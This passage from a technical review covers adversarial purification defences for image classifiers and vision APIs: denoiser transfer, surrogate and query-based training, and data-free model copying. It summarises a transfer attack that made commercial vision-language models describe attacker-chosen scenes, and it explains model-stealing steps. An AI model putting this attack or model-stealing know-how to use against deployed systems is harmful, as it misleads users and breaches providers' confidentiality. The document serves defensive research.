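The reused denoiser kept nearly all of the classifier-specific part of its accuracy gain when moved to another WideResNet, but lost about a third of it when moved to a transformer. These losses look smaller against the usual baseline, a classifier with no denoiser, because most of the gain over that baseline comes from the general diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* found that an undefended WideResNet-28-10 labelled none of its CIFAR-10 images correctly under an L-infinity attack of the same size. If undefended accuracy is close to zero for both targets, the reused denoiser kept more than 99% of the average gain on the WideResNet and about 96% on the ViT.

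These differences are small compared with the sampling error. Each run used 512 images, so a single accuracy figure is uncertain by about two points, and the matched denoiser leads by 1.9 points on the ViT. The lead was similar under all three norms, so it is probably real, but the true value of the 66% figure could easily be 50% or 80%.

Changing the classifier lowered accuracy more than using a denoiser trained for a different one. Under the L-infinity attack, even a denoiser trained for the ViT protected it on only 30.9% of images, compared with 45.3% for the WideResNet. If accuracy drops by 15 points after a defender moves a denoiser, the new classifier may simply be more fragile, and retraining the denoiser may recover little of the loss.

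The reuse test in *AMRM-Pure* starts from a WideResNet-28-10 and uses the same kind of attack, with 200 steps and 20 random runs. The attack's changes to an image are limited to 8/255 in L-infinity norm or 1.0 in L2 norm. The test covers two versions of the purifier, one based on a masked autoencoder (a network trained to restore hidden parts of an image) and one based on MaskDiT, a diffusion model. The figures are percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

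| Purifier | WideResNet-70-16, L-infinity | WideResNet-70-16, L2 | ResNet-50, L-infinity | ResNet-50, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.20 | 60.80 | 38.02 | 54.74 |
| Reused, masked autoencoder | 44.27 | 62.42 | 43.72 | 60.08 |
| Reused, MaskDiT | 58.37 | 68.55 | 54.22 | 67.15 |

The MaskDiT version scored 62.13% under the L-infinity attack on its original WideResNet-28-10, so it lost about four points when moved to the WideResNet-70-16 and about eight when moved to the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 seems harder to protect. DiffPure, which had not been tuned to any classifier, also scored 4.2 points lower on it than on the WideResNet-70-16, the same difference as for the reused purifier.

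This test does not include a purifier fine-tuned using the new classifier. Elsewhere, *AMRM-Pure* reports 63.94% for the fine-tuned MaskDiT version in front of a WideResNet-70-16, and 52.07% without fine-tuning. It does not specify which classifier guided that fine-tuning. If it was the WideResNet-70-16, the reused purifier kept 6.3 of the 11.9 points that fine-tuning added. If it was the WideResNet-28-10, the same set-up produced two results more than five points apart. Either way, the test only weakly supports the claim that such purifiers move to new classifiers without loss.

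*AMRM-Pure* took the idea of fine-tuning with the classifier's own loss from *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024). *AToP* kept the classifier frozen and fine-tuned an image-generating network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack with a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 59.6% to 72.9%. For a second purifier, an autoencoder, it rose from 44.7% to 59.2%. The main experiments cover several classifiers but do not move a purifier tuned with one of them to another, so it is unknown how much of these gains a defender would keep after switching classifiers.

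*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* covers the widest range of new classifiers. It fine-tunes a diffusion purifier on attacks guided by a WideResNet-28-10 and reports improvements on other architectures too. Under a weaker attack, with 20 steps and 10 random runs, accuracy was 51.5% on the guiding classifier, 52.5% on a WideResNet-70-16, 48.6% on a ViT, 48.1% on a ResNet-50 and 46.1% on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Accuracy varied more with a faster sampling method, from 47.9% on the guiding classifier to 35.1% on the VGG-16.

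The ranking of the five classifiers seems to reflect mainly how fragile each one is, rather than how much it differs from the WideResNet. The classifiers ranked in almost the same order under an L2 attack when the purifier was used without fine-tuning. The WideResNet-70-16 again came first and the VGG-16 last, and only the ViT and the WideResNet-28-10 changed places. The paper's comparison does not include matched purifiers for the ViT and the VGG-16, which would have settled the question.

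### New classes and new datasets

A new target may also have new labels. Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser on images from 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Under attacks made on Inception v3 at ε = 16, it raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7%. A denoiser trained on all the classes raised accuracy from 14.4% to 69.2% on the full test set. The first gain is about 92% of the second, though this comparison is rough because the test images differ. The Inception v3 that guided the 750-class denoiser's training had learned all 1,000 classes, and its logits helped by including scores for the 250 missing ones. This help would not be available for a target with entirely new labels.

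*DISCO* (2022) goes further and changes the whole dataset. Its denoiser is a small network with 1.6 million parameters that predicts the clean colour of each pixel from features of the surrounding area. It trains with a pixel loss on pairs of clean and attacked images. In this test the researchers made the attacked images with a ResNet-18, then used the denoiser to protect a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, depended on the training images as follows:

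- CIFAR-10: 77.1%
- CIFAR-100, which has similar small pictures but 100 other classes: 86.2%
- ImageNet: 74.3%

The undefended classifier scored 0%, so the ImageNet-trained denoiser achieved 96% of the gain from the CIFAR-10-trained one. The CIFAR-100-trained denoiser did better than the CIFAR-10-trained one. All three were trained with a simple one-step attack. Training on CIFAR-10 images with a stronger attack gave 85.6%, so the training attack mattered about as much as the dataset.

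Changing the classifier did no visible harm either. The denoiser trained with the stronger attack on a ResNet-18 scored 76.0% when protecting that ResNet-18, but 86.3% with a VGG-16 and 85.6% with the WideResNet. It showed no sign of having specialised to the ResNet-18, but without denoisers trained on the other two classifiers for comparison, the share of the possible gain it kept is unknown.

In an ImageNet test, *DISCO* reached 59.8% accuracy when trained on images from 100 classes, 67.8% with 500 classes, and only slightly more, 68.2%, with all 1,000. The smaller training sets also had fewer images (5,000 for 100 classes, compared with 50,000 for all 1,000), so their lower accuracy may come from having less data rather than fewer classes.

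Chen and Lu were less favourable about diffusion models. Their figure for DiffPure fell from 89.45% on CIFAR-10 to 69.0% when they applied it to CIFAR-100. Some of that drop is expected, because classifiers make more mistakes with 100 classes than with ten, and a fair comparison needs a purifier trained on CIFAR-100. But they saw a similar decline in the opposite direction, which harder labels would not explain. A diffusion purifier adds noise and then uses what it learned in training to regenerate the lost detail, so it may be more likely than a small local filter to add details that belong to the wrong dataset.

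Both sets of results come from attacks on the classifier alone. *DISCO* acknowledges that attacks on the denoiser and classifier together are more challenging, so a denoiser that transfers well in these tests may still fail against an attacker who targets both. None of the experiments used a CLIP-type model (one trained to match images with captions), so they give no direct evidence about moving a denoiser to such a model.

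### What makes transfer possible

One explanation is that photographs share regularities, such as continuous edges, similar colours in neighbouring pixels and repeating textures. A denoiser that restores these makes an image more like any classifier's training images, so it should help them all. The denoiser in *DISCO* fits this explanation well, because it works on small patches with a pixel loss and still helps after a change of classifier or dataset. The general diffusion model in DiffPure also fits. In *ADBM*, it accounted for more than 90% of the reused purifier's average accuracy on both targets.

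The other explanation is that classifiers share weaknesses. Networks trained on the same pictures come to depend on some of the same patterns, which is why one altered image can fool several of them. A denoiser that learns to protect those patterns for one classifier will then protect them for others. *ADBM* offers a version of this as a guess, suggesting that its denoiser transfers because adversarial perturbations do. Liao and colleagues similarly described their denoiser as adding "anti-adversarial" perturbations, which they expected to work on other models, as attacks do.

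The results are hard to explain by image statistics alone. The logit-guided denoiser produced images that were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were, yet the ResNet benefited almost as much from them as from its own denoiser. If transfer depended only on restoring a natural photograph, these images should have helped the ResNet little. The ResNet attacks in the training set weaken this evidence somewhat, but the guiding logits came only from Inception v3.

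In Salman and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a denoiser fine-tuned with one ResNet generally gave a different ResNet higher certified accuracy than a pixel-trained denoiser did. Transferable attacks cannot explain this, because the denoiser was trained only on images with random noise added. Preserving some of the same details must have helped both ResNets. This suggests a broader form of the shared-weakness explanation, in which classifiers use the same features to recognise objects, whether or not an attacker exploits them.

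The fine-tuning experiment in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* helps separate the two effects. Under an L-infinity attack, fine-tuning helped only when it used perturbations chosen to fool the guiding classifier. The paper also reports gains on classifiers not used in the training, so some of what the denoiser learned from the guiding classifier's weaknesses must have applied to the others.

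These results suggest that common image statistics provide most of the protection, and that shared features add a smaller amount that transfers less well. The ViT result in *ADBM*, where about a third of that added protection disappeared, is consistent with this, but one transformer and a two-point difference are too little evidence to establish it. A more decisive experiment would move one denoiser to classifiers that differ from the original only in training images, then to classifiers that differ only in architecture, and compare it with a denoiser matched to each classifier.

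## Training on surrogates when the target is hidden

A customer of an image-labelling API can train a denoiser with surrogate models and then put it in front of the API. Reusing a denoiser this way is harder than in most of the tests above, because the customer may not know the target model's architecture, its training images or even its full list of labels.

### Choosing surrogates and training through them

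The procedure of Salman and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose one or more pretrained classifiers that handle the same kind of image as the target.
2. Train a denoiser on noisy images with the pixel loss.
3. Fine-tune it with the stability loss. Each noisy image goes through the denoiser and then through a surrogate, and the gradient flows back through the surrogate to the denoiser.
4. Attach the denoiser to the target. The defender's own computer makes the noisy copies and cleans them, then sends them to the API and counts the labels that come back.
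5. Test the pipeline on images from outside the training set, and run the same test with no denoiser and with the pixel-trained one.

Good results on the surrogate do not guarantee good results on the target, so the final test has to use the target. A defender who tries several denoisers should pick the best using one set of images and measure its accuracy on another. Otherwise the measured accuracy will be slightly too high.

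On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues needed up to 14 surrogates to do stability training from scratch, but only one to fine-tune after pixel training. The extra surrogates mattered most at high noise levels.

Training from scratch probably needs more surrogates because the stability loss is low for any image that the surrogate labels correctly. With one surrogate, the denoiser can therefore learn to produce patterns that don't help other networks classify the image. Each additional surrogate rules out some of these patterns.

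Using many surrogates also takes more computation. If every batch of images goes through all 14 networks, that part of the work grows about fourteenfold. Alternating between networks avoids this, but the denoiser then learns less from each one. Salman and colleagues released a separate training script for several surrogates. On ImageNet, where fine-tuning with a single ResNet took 36 hours or more, a defender would do better to start with the pixel loss and one surrogate. If there is time for a second, a vision transformer seems a sensible addition to a ResNet, since *ADBM* lost more when moved to a transformer than when moved to another WideResNet. The 2020 experiments by Salman and colleagues do not test that combination.

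### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues tried the method on the image-labelling services of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Clarifai. They used 100 images drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. *Certify online Vision API* (2020), the guide to their code, includes these images so that others can repeat the test. They certified each image using 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 and took the highest-scoring label in each reply as the service's answer.

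Salman and colleagues compared smoothing without a denoiser, with a pixel-trained denoiser, and with denoisers fine-tuned on surrogates. Without a denoiser, the services labelled the noisy copies poorly and the guarantees were trivial. Denoising made useful guarantees possible without any knowledge of the models behind the services. They call the work a starting point and name stronger guarantees for unknown classifiers as a next step.

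The code that Microsoft released for the experiment takes the service's own label for the clean image as the "true" class, unlike the ImageNet tables above. If a service labels a wolf as a dog and the vote over noisy copies also returns "dog", the image counts as correct. The score is therefore the share of images on which the service provably keeps its original label. It can't be compared directly with the 48% that a reused denoiser reached on a ResNet-50 at radius 0.25, because that figure counts only images that were given the correct ImageNet label.

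A practical reason for this choice was that the services use labels that do not match ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Where the ImageNet label is a particular breed of dog, a service might answer "dog", "pet" or "mammal", and someone would have to decide which of these to accept.

The label vocabulary also affects the vote. When labels tie, as in the AWS tulip example, a little noise can break the tie in either direction. If half the noisy copies are labeled "flower" and half "plant", neither label has a majority, so the procedure certifies nothing even though both labels are correct.

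A defender can avoid this by sorting the labels into categories before the vote. The sorting rule counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate stays valid as long as the defender fixes the rule in advance. The categories have to suit the application. A guarantee that a picture will still be classified as a "plant" is easy to obtain, but it does not stop an attacker from changing the label from "tulip" to "cactus". The rule also needs a category for empty replies, because a service that drops labels below a confidence threshold may return nothing for a badly denoised copy.

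The sample is small. If a pipeline certifies 50 of 100 images, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Comparing two denoisers on the same images is somewhat more precise, because only the images on which they differ matter. If they differ on 20, one denoiser would have to certify at least 15 of those, a lead of ten points, to make chance an unlikely explanation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that denoising helps these services than that fine-tuning on surrogates improves on the pixel loss alone.

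Cost is the obvious reason for such small numbers. The example command in the guide uses 20 noisy copies to choose a label and 100 more to certify it, so one test of 100 images takes 12,000 queries. Testing each denoiser this way would cost about $29 at the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, or about $24,000 with the 100,000 copies per image that Cohen and colleagues used. But 100 copies cannot certify a radius above about 0.38 at this noise level.

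Salman and colleagues also published their query logs, and their code can recompute the certificates from them, so readers can check the 2020 results without contacting the services. The logs don't show how the same denoisers would perform with the services' current models.

### Copying the target when there is no training data

Salman and colleagues had ImageNet's training images and classifiers trained on them, but a defender may have neither. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case with DBMA, which makes its own surrogate by copying the target. The main target is an AlexNet, an early and fairly small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, rather than a commercial service. The defender can query this network but can't see its weights or training images.

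The first step is model stealing, a technique that attackers developed. The defender trains an image generator on whatever other images are available, then uses it to search for synthetic images that the target labels with high confidence. The defender then trains the surrogate, here a ResNet-18, to give the same outputs as the target on those images. "Data-free" means only that the defender doesn't use the target's training data.

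The second step filters the image using a wavelet transform, which splits it into a coarse version and a set of detail coefficients that record edges and textures at different scales. Nayak and colleagues found that attacks mostly disturb the details, and that the undisturbed coefficients tend to be large. Their filter keeps the coarse version and the largest k% of the detail coefficients, sets the others to zero and converts the result back into an image.

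To choose k, the defender uses the surrogate to attack the synthetic images, filters both the clean and attacked versions, and has the target label them. The defender then measures how often a filtered clean image keeps its label and how often a filtered attacked image gets the label of the clean original, and picks the k at which the sum of the two rates stops rising. On CIFAR-10, this was 16. Keeping no details cut the target's accuracy on clean images to 31.2%, while keeping half of them left it unchanged at 82.6% but gave almost no protection.

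The third step trains a U-Net, called the regenerator, to restore what the filter removed. Its loss has three parts:

L = −cos(S(R(u)), S(x)) + KL(S(R(v)), S(R(u))) + ‖R(u) − x‖₁ + ‖R(v) − x‖₁

Here x is a synthetic image, u is its filtered version, and v is the filtered version of its attacked copy. R is the regenerator and S is the surrogate. The cosine term encourages the regenerator to restore images so that the surrogate's response to them matches its response to the originals. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, penalises differences between the surrogate's responses to the attacked and clean versions. The last two terms form a pixel loss.

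The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the AlexNet labelled correctly. The attack, AutoAttack, could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The attacker computed the changes on a copy of the pipeline with a smaller architecture, AlexNet-half.

| Defence | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.58 | 11.65 |
| Filter only | 77.92 | 34.02 |
| Regenerator only | 77.03 | 37.16 |
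| Filter and regenerator, pixel loss only | 78.85 | 35.51 |
| Filter and regenerator, pixel and KL losses | 65.94 | 46.14 |
| Filter and regenerator, all three losses | 73.77 | 50.63 |

With only a pixel loss, the regenerator added 1.5 points to the filter's score alone. The losses that use the surrogate added another 15. This agrees with what Liao and colleagues found using real weights, and shows that even a copied classifier can usefully guide training. However, the KL term has to be combined with something else. Used alone, it reduced clean accuracy to 9.8%, about the level of guessing, presumably because a regenerator can satisfy it by making the surrogate give similar outputs for all images.

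The full defence lowers clean accuracy by nearly nine points. The drop was smaller on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, where clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 90.9%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.8% to 71.7%, although the attack there could change each value by only 4 levels.

### How far the copied-model results can be trusted

In all the attacks on DBMA, the attacker queried the defended pipeline, trained a network to imitate it, and computed the perturbations on that copy, never computing gradients through the actual regenerator. The surviving accuracy therefore depends heavily on how good the attacker's copy is, as Nayak and colleagues found when they varied the architecture on both sides. The figures below are accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

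| Defender's surrogate | Attacker copies with AlexNet-half | Attacker copies with AlexNet | Attacker copies with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.65 | 8.55 | – |
| AlexNet-half | 47.83 | 35.37 | 26.79 |
| AlexNet | 48.50 | 36.93 | 28.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 50.63 | 40.56 | 29.48 |

An attacker who used the target's own architecture reduced the best defence from 50.63% to 40.56%, and one who used a ResNet-18 reduced it to 29.48%. The defender's choice of surrogate changed the result by at most five points. The ResNet-18 was a slightly better surrogate than an AlexNet, even though the target was an AlexNet. Nayak and colleagues explain this by saying that larger networks make more accurate copies. This is encouraging for a defender because it suggests that a surrogate's accuracy matters more than whether it shares the target's architecture.

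Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps, reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack in these tests, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger benchmark. PGD left 31.72% accuracy where AutoAttack left 40.56%, and 21.93% where AutoAttack left 29.48%. AutoAttack's images may carry over less well from the copy to the real pipeline. The lower PGD figures are the better guide to DBMA's robustness.

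Results were similar for a larger target, a ResNet-34. Adding a DBMA defence trained with an AlexNet surrogate lowered its clean accuracy from 95.66% to 87.06%. When the attacker used a ResNet-18 copy of the target, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.82% to 25.11%. The experiments do not include a denoiser trained with the target's real weights, so they don't show how much of the gain is kept when a surrogate replaces them.

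Defenders who receive only the top label can also use the method. When Nayak and colleagues replaced their copying technique with one that needs no scores, accuracy was almost the same, at 72.45% on clean images and 51.0% under AutoAttack. Attackers can also use that technique to make their attacks stronger. With an AlexNet copy made this way, they cut accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.57%.

Copying a commercial service raises problems that copying an AlexNet on the researcher's own machine does not. Choosing k alone means testing up to 50 values on two versions of every synthetic image. With 10,000 images, that can take a million queries, or about $2,400 at Clarifai's quoted price, before counting the queries that train the copy. A general labelling service also has far more than ten labels, and the copy has to learn all those that matter to the customer.

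A customer should read the terms of service, and preferably get written consent, before starting to copy a provider's model. Nayak and colleagues themselves describe model stealing as a threat to the owner's confidentiality, and a provider that sees a long run of synthetic images cannot easily tell a defender from a thief. The customer should also protect the copy, because anyone who obtains it can use it to compute attacks on the service.

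### When no suitable surrogate exists

Zhang and colleagues object that a defender may know too little about a medical system to choose a surrogate for it. They add that copying the target instead can take a very large number of queries, even for a task as simple as reading handwritten digits.

The objection is sound for medical images, and the four-service experiment doesn't resolve it. Salman and colleagues didn't know the architectures behind those services, but they knew that the services label everyday photographs, for which good public classifiers exist. DBMA doesn't resolve it either, because both of its datasets consist of small colour pictures in ten classes. A generator trained on ordinary pictures might never produce anything like a brain scan. The copy could then agree with the target on synthetic images but disagree on real ones.

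The objection is weaker against the first stage of training, because a hospital with unlabelled scans can train a denoiser on them with the pixel loss. Only the fine-tuning needs a surrogate, and training from queries to the target can replace the surrogate, though this has drawbacks.

A defender can also check a candidate surrogate before relying on it. The stability loss is useful only if the surrogate tends to change its label on the same denoised images as the target. To test this, the defender can send a few hundred clean images and their denoised versions to both models and record when each one changes its label. The models can use different label sets, because the comparison uses only whether the label changed. If the surrogate keeps its label on most of the images where the target changes label, fine-tuning will correct the wrong errors, and the defender should keep the pixel-trained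 denoiser.

### Vision-language models behind current APIs

Many customers now send images to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and reply in free text. Attackers already use surrogates against these models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) computed perturbations on open models, including CLIP and Qwen-VL, and sent the altered images to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make them describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded in up to 93% of cases without prior queries to the commercial model, and in up to 97% when the attacker first used queries to find the most vulnerable parts of the image.

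These results suggest that open models have enough in common with commercial ones to serve as surrogates for a defender too, but the evidence is weaker for defense than for attack. An attacker needs only one weakness that the open and commercial models share, while a denoiser has to preserve everything the commercial model relies on. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also show that ten image encoders attend to noticeably different parts of the same picture, which they treat as an obstacle for attackers.

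Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of a denoiser trained on surrogates and then placed in front of a commercial vision-language API. The four-service experiment from 2020 is still the closest evidence. Several recent defences include parts of such a system, but each lacks something an API customer would need.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, train a small denoiser to remove random noise in front of a frozen image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. They then prove that an attack of L2 length ε cannot turn the smoothed features too far from the clean ones:

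cosine similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two sets of features point in the same direction. S is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the features withstand random noise, and Φ and σ are as in randomized smoothing. If S = 0.9 and the attack's length is half of σ, the similarity is at least 0.57. But the denoiser works with a second module that adjusts the encoder's features, and both this module and the calculation of S need access to those features, which an API does not expose. A customer could use the denoiser by itself, without the guarantee and probably with less protection.

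Other methods have the same problem. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes input purification as a flexible defence that needs no retraining, but some of its examples correct the image's features instead of its pixels. Those examples cannot work in front of an API, where the defence must return an ordinary image.

*CoDefend* (2025) is designed for hidden targets. It cleans the image with a diffusion model and adds protective text to the user's request. Two open models, BLIP and BLIP-2, serve as surrogates to help find good text, and a language model then learns to write it. So the surrogates help train the language model, not the denoiser.

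Free-text replies also make certification harder, because two correct descriptions of one picture may share few words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that give such replies, providing a provable defense against image attacks. A common approach, described by Xia and colleagues, is to reduce the replies to a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and take the vote over those. An API customer could do the same by asking the model to choose from a fixed list, much as a customer of an older service would group its labels.

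Image size is another obstacle. Denoisers for ImageNet classifiers usually work on pictures of about 224 or 256 pixels a side, while people send vision-language models whole screenshots and documents. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, using a diffusion denoiser that had not been trained with it. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels before denoising lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 35.7 percentage points. Denoising the full-sized image in overlapping tiles reduced it by only 4.0 points. Shrinking lowered the accuracy of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 58.8 points.

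Tiling also preserved the denoiser's protection against attacks. Lin and colleagues had the model choose a product from a web-shop page on which an attacker had visibly altered one of the photographs. With the tiled denoiser, the model chose correctly on 85% of the attacked pages. Simple measures such as JPEG compression achieved at most 40% when limited to settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than the denoiser did. The attacker knew the model but not the defence, and the test used only 60 pages. The results suggest fine-tuning a denoiser for such an API on full-resolution tiles and including small text in the test images, since a surrogate trained on centred photographs of single objects would do little to teach the denoiser to keep small text legible.

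## Training from queries alone

If the target returns scores, the defender can train the denoiser on the target's own responses instead of those of surrogate models. To do this, the defender alters a denoised image slightly, queries the target again and measures how the scores change. On CIFAR-10, this produced denoisers nearly as good as those trained with the target's weights, but it takes billions of queries, and the results on larger images are weaker.

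### Where the gradient stops

In each training step, a noisy image goes through the denoiser, which has weights θ, and comes out as z = D(x + δ). The target scores z, and the stability loss ℓ(z) is high if those scores don't favour the label of the clean image. To improve the denoiser, the defender needs the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

∇_θ ℓ = (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_z ℓ

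The factor ∂z/∂θ describes how the denoiser's output changes with its weights, and the defender can compute it because they own the denoiser. The factor ∇_z ℓ describes how the loss changes with each value in the denoised image. Computing it exactly requires backpropagating through the target, which an API does not allow. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace ∇_z ℓ with a zeroth-order estimate and leave the rest of the training step unchanged.

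They compare two estimators. The random-direction estimator moves the whole image a small distance μ in each of q random directions u₁ to u_q, all of length 1:

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ (d/μ) [ℓ(z + μuᵢ) − ℓ(z)] uᵢ

Here d is the number of values in z. The coordinate-wise estimator changes one value at a time, with eⱼ as the direction that changes only value j:

ĝ = Σⱼ (1/μ) [ℓ(z + μeⱼ) − ℓ(z)] eⱼ

The random-direction estimator takes q + 1 queries, and the defender can choose q. The coordinate-wise estimator always takes d + 1. Zhang and colleagues set μ to 0.005 for both.

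Suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (3, 4). Raising the first value by 0.005 raises the loss by 0.015, and raising the second raises it by 0.020. Dividing each change by 0.005 recovers (3, 4). If the defender instead moves in the random direction (0.6, −0.8), the loss falls by 0.007 and the estimate is

(2/0.005) × (−0.007) × (0.6, −0.8) = (−1.68, 2.24)

which has the wrong sign for the first value. The direction (0.8, 0.6) raises the loss by 0.024 and gives (7.68, 5.76). The average of these two estimates is exactly (3, 4), but only because the two directions are at right angles. Random directions usually overlap, so their average approaches the true gradient slowly.

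The variance of the random-direction estimate is of order d/q. If the loss is close to linear over such a small step, the variance is (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the true gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with 192 directions the factor is 3,071/192, or about 16, and the typical error is four times as long as the gradient. Averaging over a batch of images cancels some of this error. For a single image, the defender would need about 3,000 directions to reduce the error to the length of the gradient, which takes almost as many queries as changing every value in turn.

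### Passing the estimate back to the denoiser

The defender still has to multiply the estimate by ∂z/∂θ, which has one entry for every pair of a denoiser weight and an output value. For a denoiser with 500,000 weights and CIFAR-10 images, that is about 1.5 billion entries per image. Zhang and colleagues avoid computing them individually:

1. Run the noisy image through the denoiser to get z.
2. Query the target and compute the gradient estimate, a.
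3. Treat a as a list of constants. Multiply each output of the denoiser by the matching entry of a and add up the products, which gives the scalar product aᵀD(x + δ).
4. Differentiate this single number with respect to θ by ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through a network.

Because a stays constant, the derivative of the scalar product with respect to θ is (∂z/∂θ)ᵀa, the product the defender needs. A positive entry in a means that raising the corresponding pixel value would raise the loss, so reducing the scalar product trains the denoiser to lower that pixel value.

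Only step 2 uses queries, and their number depends on the size of the image, not the denoiser. A defender can therefore use a larger denoiser without making more queries per step.

### Direct estimation and its failure

Zhang and colleagues first applied this procedure to denoised smoothing for a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, and called the result ZO-DS (ZO for zeroth-order). At radius 0.5, its certified accuracy was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for denoised smoothing with true gradients. Its accuracy on clean images was 44.81%, compared with 71.80%. Direct estimation achieved very little, since Salman and colleagues had certified 3% of images at that radius for a ResNet-110 without any denoiser.

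Using more queries raised certified accuracy from 0.60% with 20 random directions per estimate to 4.78% with 100, but only to 5.06% with 192. Even 192 directions cover only a sixteenth of the image's dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues ruled out the coordinate-wise estimator because it required too many queries.

### Estimating in 192 dimensions instead of 3,072

Their solution, ZO-AE-DS, adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The encoder does the compressing and the decoder does the rebuilding. For CIFAR-10, the code has 192 numbers. Training works as follows:

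1. Train the autoencoder to reproduce clean images, using a pixel loss and ordinary gradients. This takes no queries.
2. Freeze the decoder and attach it to the API. The two together form a new hidden model that takes a 192-number code and returns scores.
3. Pass a noisy image through the denoiser and then the encoder to get its code.
4. Decode the code into an image, query the API and compute the loss. Then change each of the 192 numbers slightly, one at a time, decoding and querying again each time. This takes 193 calls in total.
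5. Use the scalar-product method to pass the estimate back through the encoder and the denoiser, and update both. The full training loss also includes a pixel loss, which needs no queries.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for every image in every pass through the training set. After training, an image goes through the denoiser, encoder and decoder in turn, and the API still receives an ordinary picture, so the three parts act as one denoiser.

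The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The error column, calculated from the variance formula, gives the typical error for one image as a multiple of the gradient's length. It excludes the small error from using a finite step.

| How the gradient was obtained | Sampling error | Clean images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder, 192 random directions | 4.0 | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
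| Autoencoder, 20 random directions | 3.1 | 42.72 | 29.57 | 17.85 | 8.52 |
| Autoencoder, 192 random directions | 1.0 | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
| Autoencoder, 192 coordinates | 0 | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| Autoencoder, true gradients | 0 | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| No autoencoder, true gradients | 0 | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |

At all three radii, certified accuracy with estimated gradients rises as the sampling error falls, which supports the explanation that variance was the main problem. With the autoencoder, 20 random directions worked better at these radii than 192 did without it.

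The right comparison for the 35.50% is the 38.50% in the row below it, which uses the same networks and true gradients. If the undefended accuracy is about 3%, as Salman and colleagues found, the query-trained denoiser kept about 92% of the gain achieved with true gradients. The autoencoder explains why it also beat ordinary denoised smoothing, which reached 30.22% with full access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder acts as an extra smoothing step. It probably discards some of the noise, because a 192-number code is too small to hold it.

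Freezing the decoder barely lowers certified accuracy. With true gradients, training the whole autoencoder gave 38.88% at radius 0.5, while training only the encoder and denoiser gave 38.50%. A code of 96 numbers, also tested with true gradients, gave 37.09%. The smaller code would halve the number of queries, so it looks like a good choice for anyone who has to pay for them.

Starting from a pixel-trained denoiser, which would have saved more queries, gave only 26.26% at radius 0.5, nine points less than training from scratch. Zhang and colleagues think the pretrained denoiser gets stuck in a poor local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help. In surrogate training, by contrast, a denoiser that began with the pixel loss needed fewer surrogates.

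The method also worked with a VGG-16 as the target. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 34.39%, compared with 34.6% with true gradients. This shows that the training procedure works on another architecture, but the experiments didn't test how much of its gain a query-trained denoiser would keep when placed in front of a second classifier.

### Larger images

The autoencoder has to compress larger images more heavily. For STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels, Zhang and colleagues used a code of 576 numbers. For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used 1,152 numbers, a compression of about 130 to 1. Results are percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

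| Dataset | Values per image | Code length | True gradients, no autoencoder | True gradients, autoencoder | Queries, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 30.22 | 38.50 | 35.50 |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 576 | 21.61 | 34.85 | 26.70 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 150,528 | 1,152 | 68.87 | 53.60 | 43.13 |

On the ImageNet subset, the query-trained denoiser scored almost 26 points below ordinary white-box denoised smoothing. The autoencoder accounts for about 15 of those points, since it lowers accuracy from 68.87% to 53.60% even with true gradients. The other ten or so come from estimating the gradients. More queries could reduce only the gradient-estimation loss, because the decoder cannot restore details lost in encoding.

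The choice of estimator mattered more here than on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues used the same 1,152 queries on random directions, certified accuracy was only 11.67%.

### Removing the autoencoder from ImageNet training

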